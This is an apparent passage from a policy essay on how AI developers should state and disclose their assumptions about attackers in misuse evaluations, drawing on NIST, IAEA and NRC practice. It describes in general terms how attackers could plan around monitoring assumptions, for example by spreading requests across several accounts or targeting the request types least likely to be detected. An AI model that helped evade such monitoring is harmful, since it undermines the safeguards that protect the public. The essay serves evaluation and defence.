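A detailed statement of assumptions can make a result look more reassuring than it is. If a developer reports that its model gives little help to two fraudsters with $5,000, people may remember only that it gives little help. The result doesn't cover professional gangs, even if the developer carefully recorded why it left them out.

If 10,000 pairs like this one tried, the rise in the success rate from 10 to 17 per cent would mean about 700 more successful pairs. The statement should therefore include at least a very rough estimate of how many such people there are. The Frontier Model Forum lists as an open question whether to define uplift by its effect on a whole population of novices or on one actor who could do great damage.

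Developers may also prepare only for the stated attacker. Suppose a company knows that testers will simulate two attackers sharing one account. It could monitor single accounts well enough to pass but miss real criminals who spread their requests over five. This can happen without any dishonesty, because engineers naturally fix the failures that tests reveal.

NIST recommends using red teams that are independent of the developer and have incentives to succeed, and leaving a margin of safety for what attackers may learn after release. Assessors could also publish a range for each field, such as one to ten accounts, and choose the exact values only when the test begins. The developer would then have to prepare for the whole range. This wouldn't help against an attacker outside that range, so some testers should be free to ignore the statement.

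### What to publish and what to keep secret

The IAEA wants states to keep their design basis threats (DBTs) secret so that attackers can't plan around them. In the same way, a criminal who reads that an AI developer assumed each adversary would use only one account can plan around that assumption by opening a second.

AI developers have less reason than facility operators to keep their adversary assumptions secret. Attackers can learn a good deal about a public AI service by using it, whereas they can't repeatedly test a facility's guards. Many more outsiders also need to know these assumptions, including hospitals that must prepare for attackers the developer left out and researchers who want to check a claim about "novices".

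NIST recommends sharing threat profiles with other companies and the public, except where they contain classified or highly sensitive information. It warns that harmless-looking details in chemistry and biology can become dangerous when combined, and advises sharing some results only with a limited group of organisations and evaluators. CSIS similarly wants developers to disclose enough for an audit without publishing instructions for misuse.

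In computer security, people already publish general descriptions of attackers. In November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems for public comment. It classifies attackers by their goals, capabilities and knowledge, which resemble several of the fields above.

For most harms, a developer could publish the actor, skill, money, time, access, comparison and exclusions, since nobody could learn from these how to carry out an attack. It should usually withhold the steps of a biological attack, the exact signs its monitoring looks for, and any bypass of its filters that still works. Independent evaluators could see the withheld details under confidentiality agreements.

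The NRC keeps the number of attackers in its DBT secret, though outsiders would need it to judge the standard. AI developers can usually publish the number of attackers they assume. In the extortion example, the 10 per cent chance of detection is more sensitive, especially if it differs between kinds of request, because criminals could use it to choose the kind the developer is least likely to notice.
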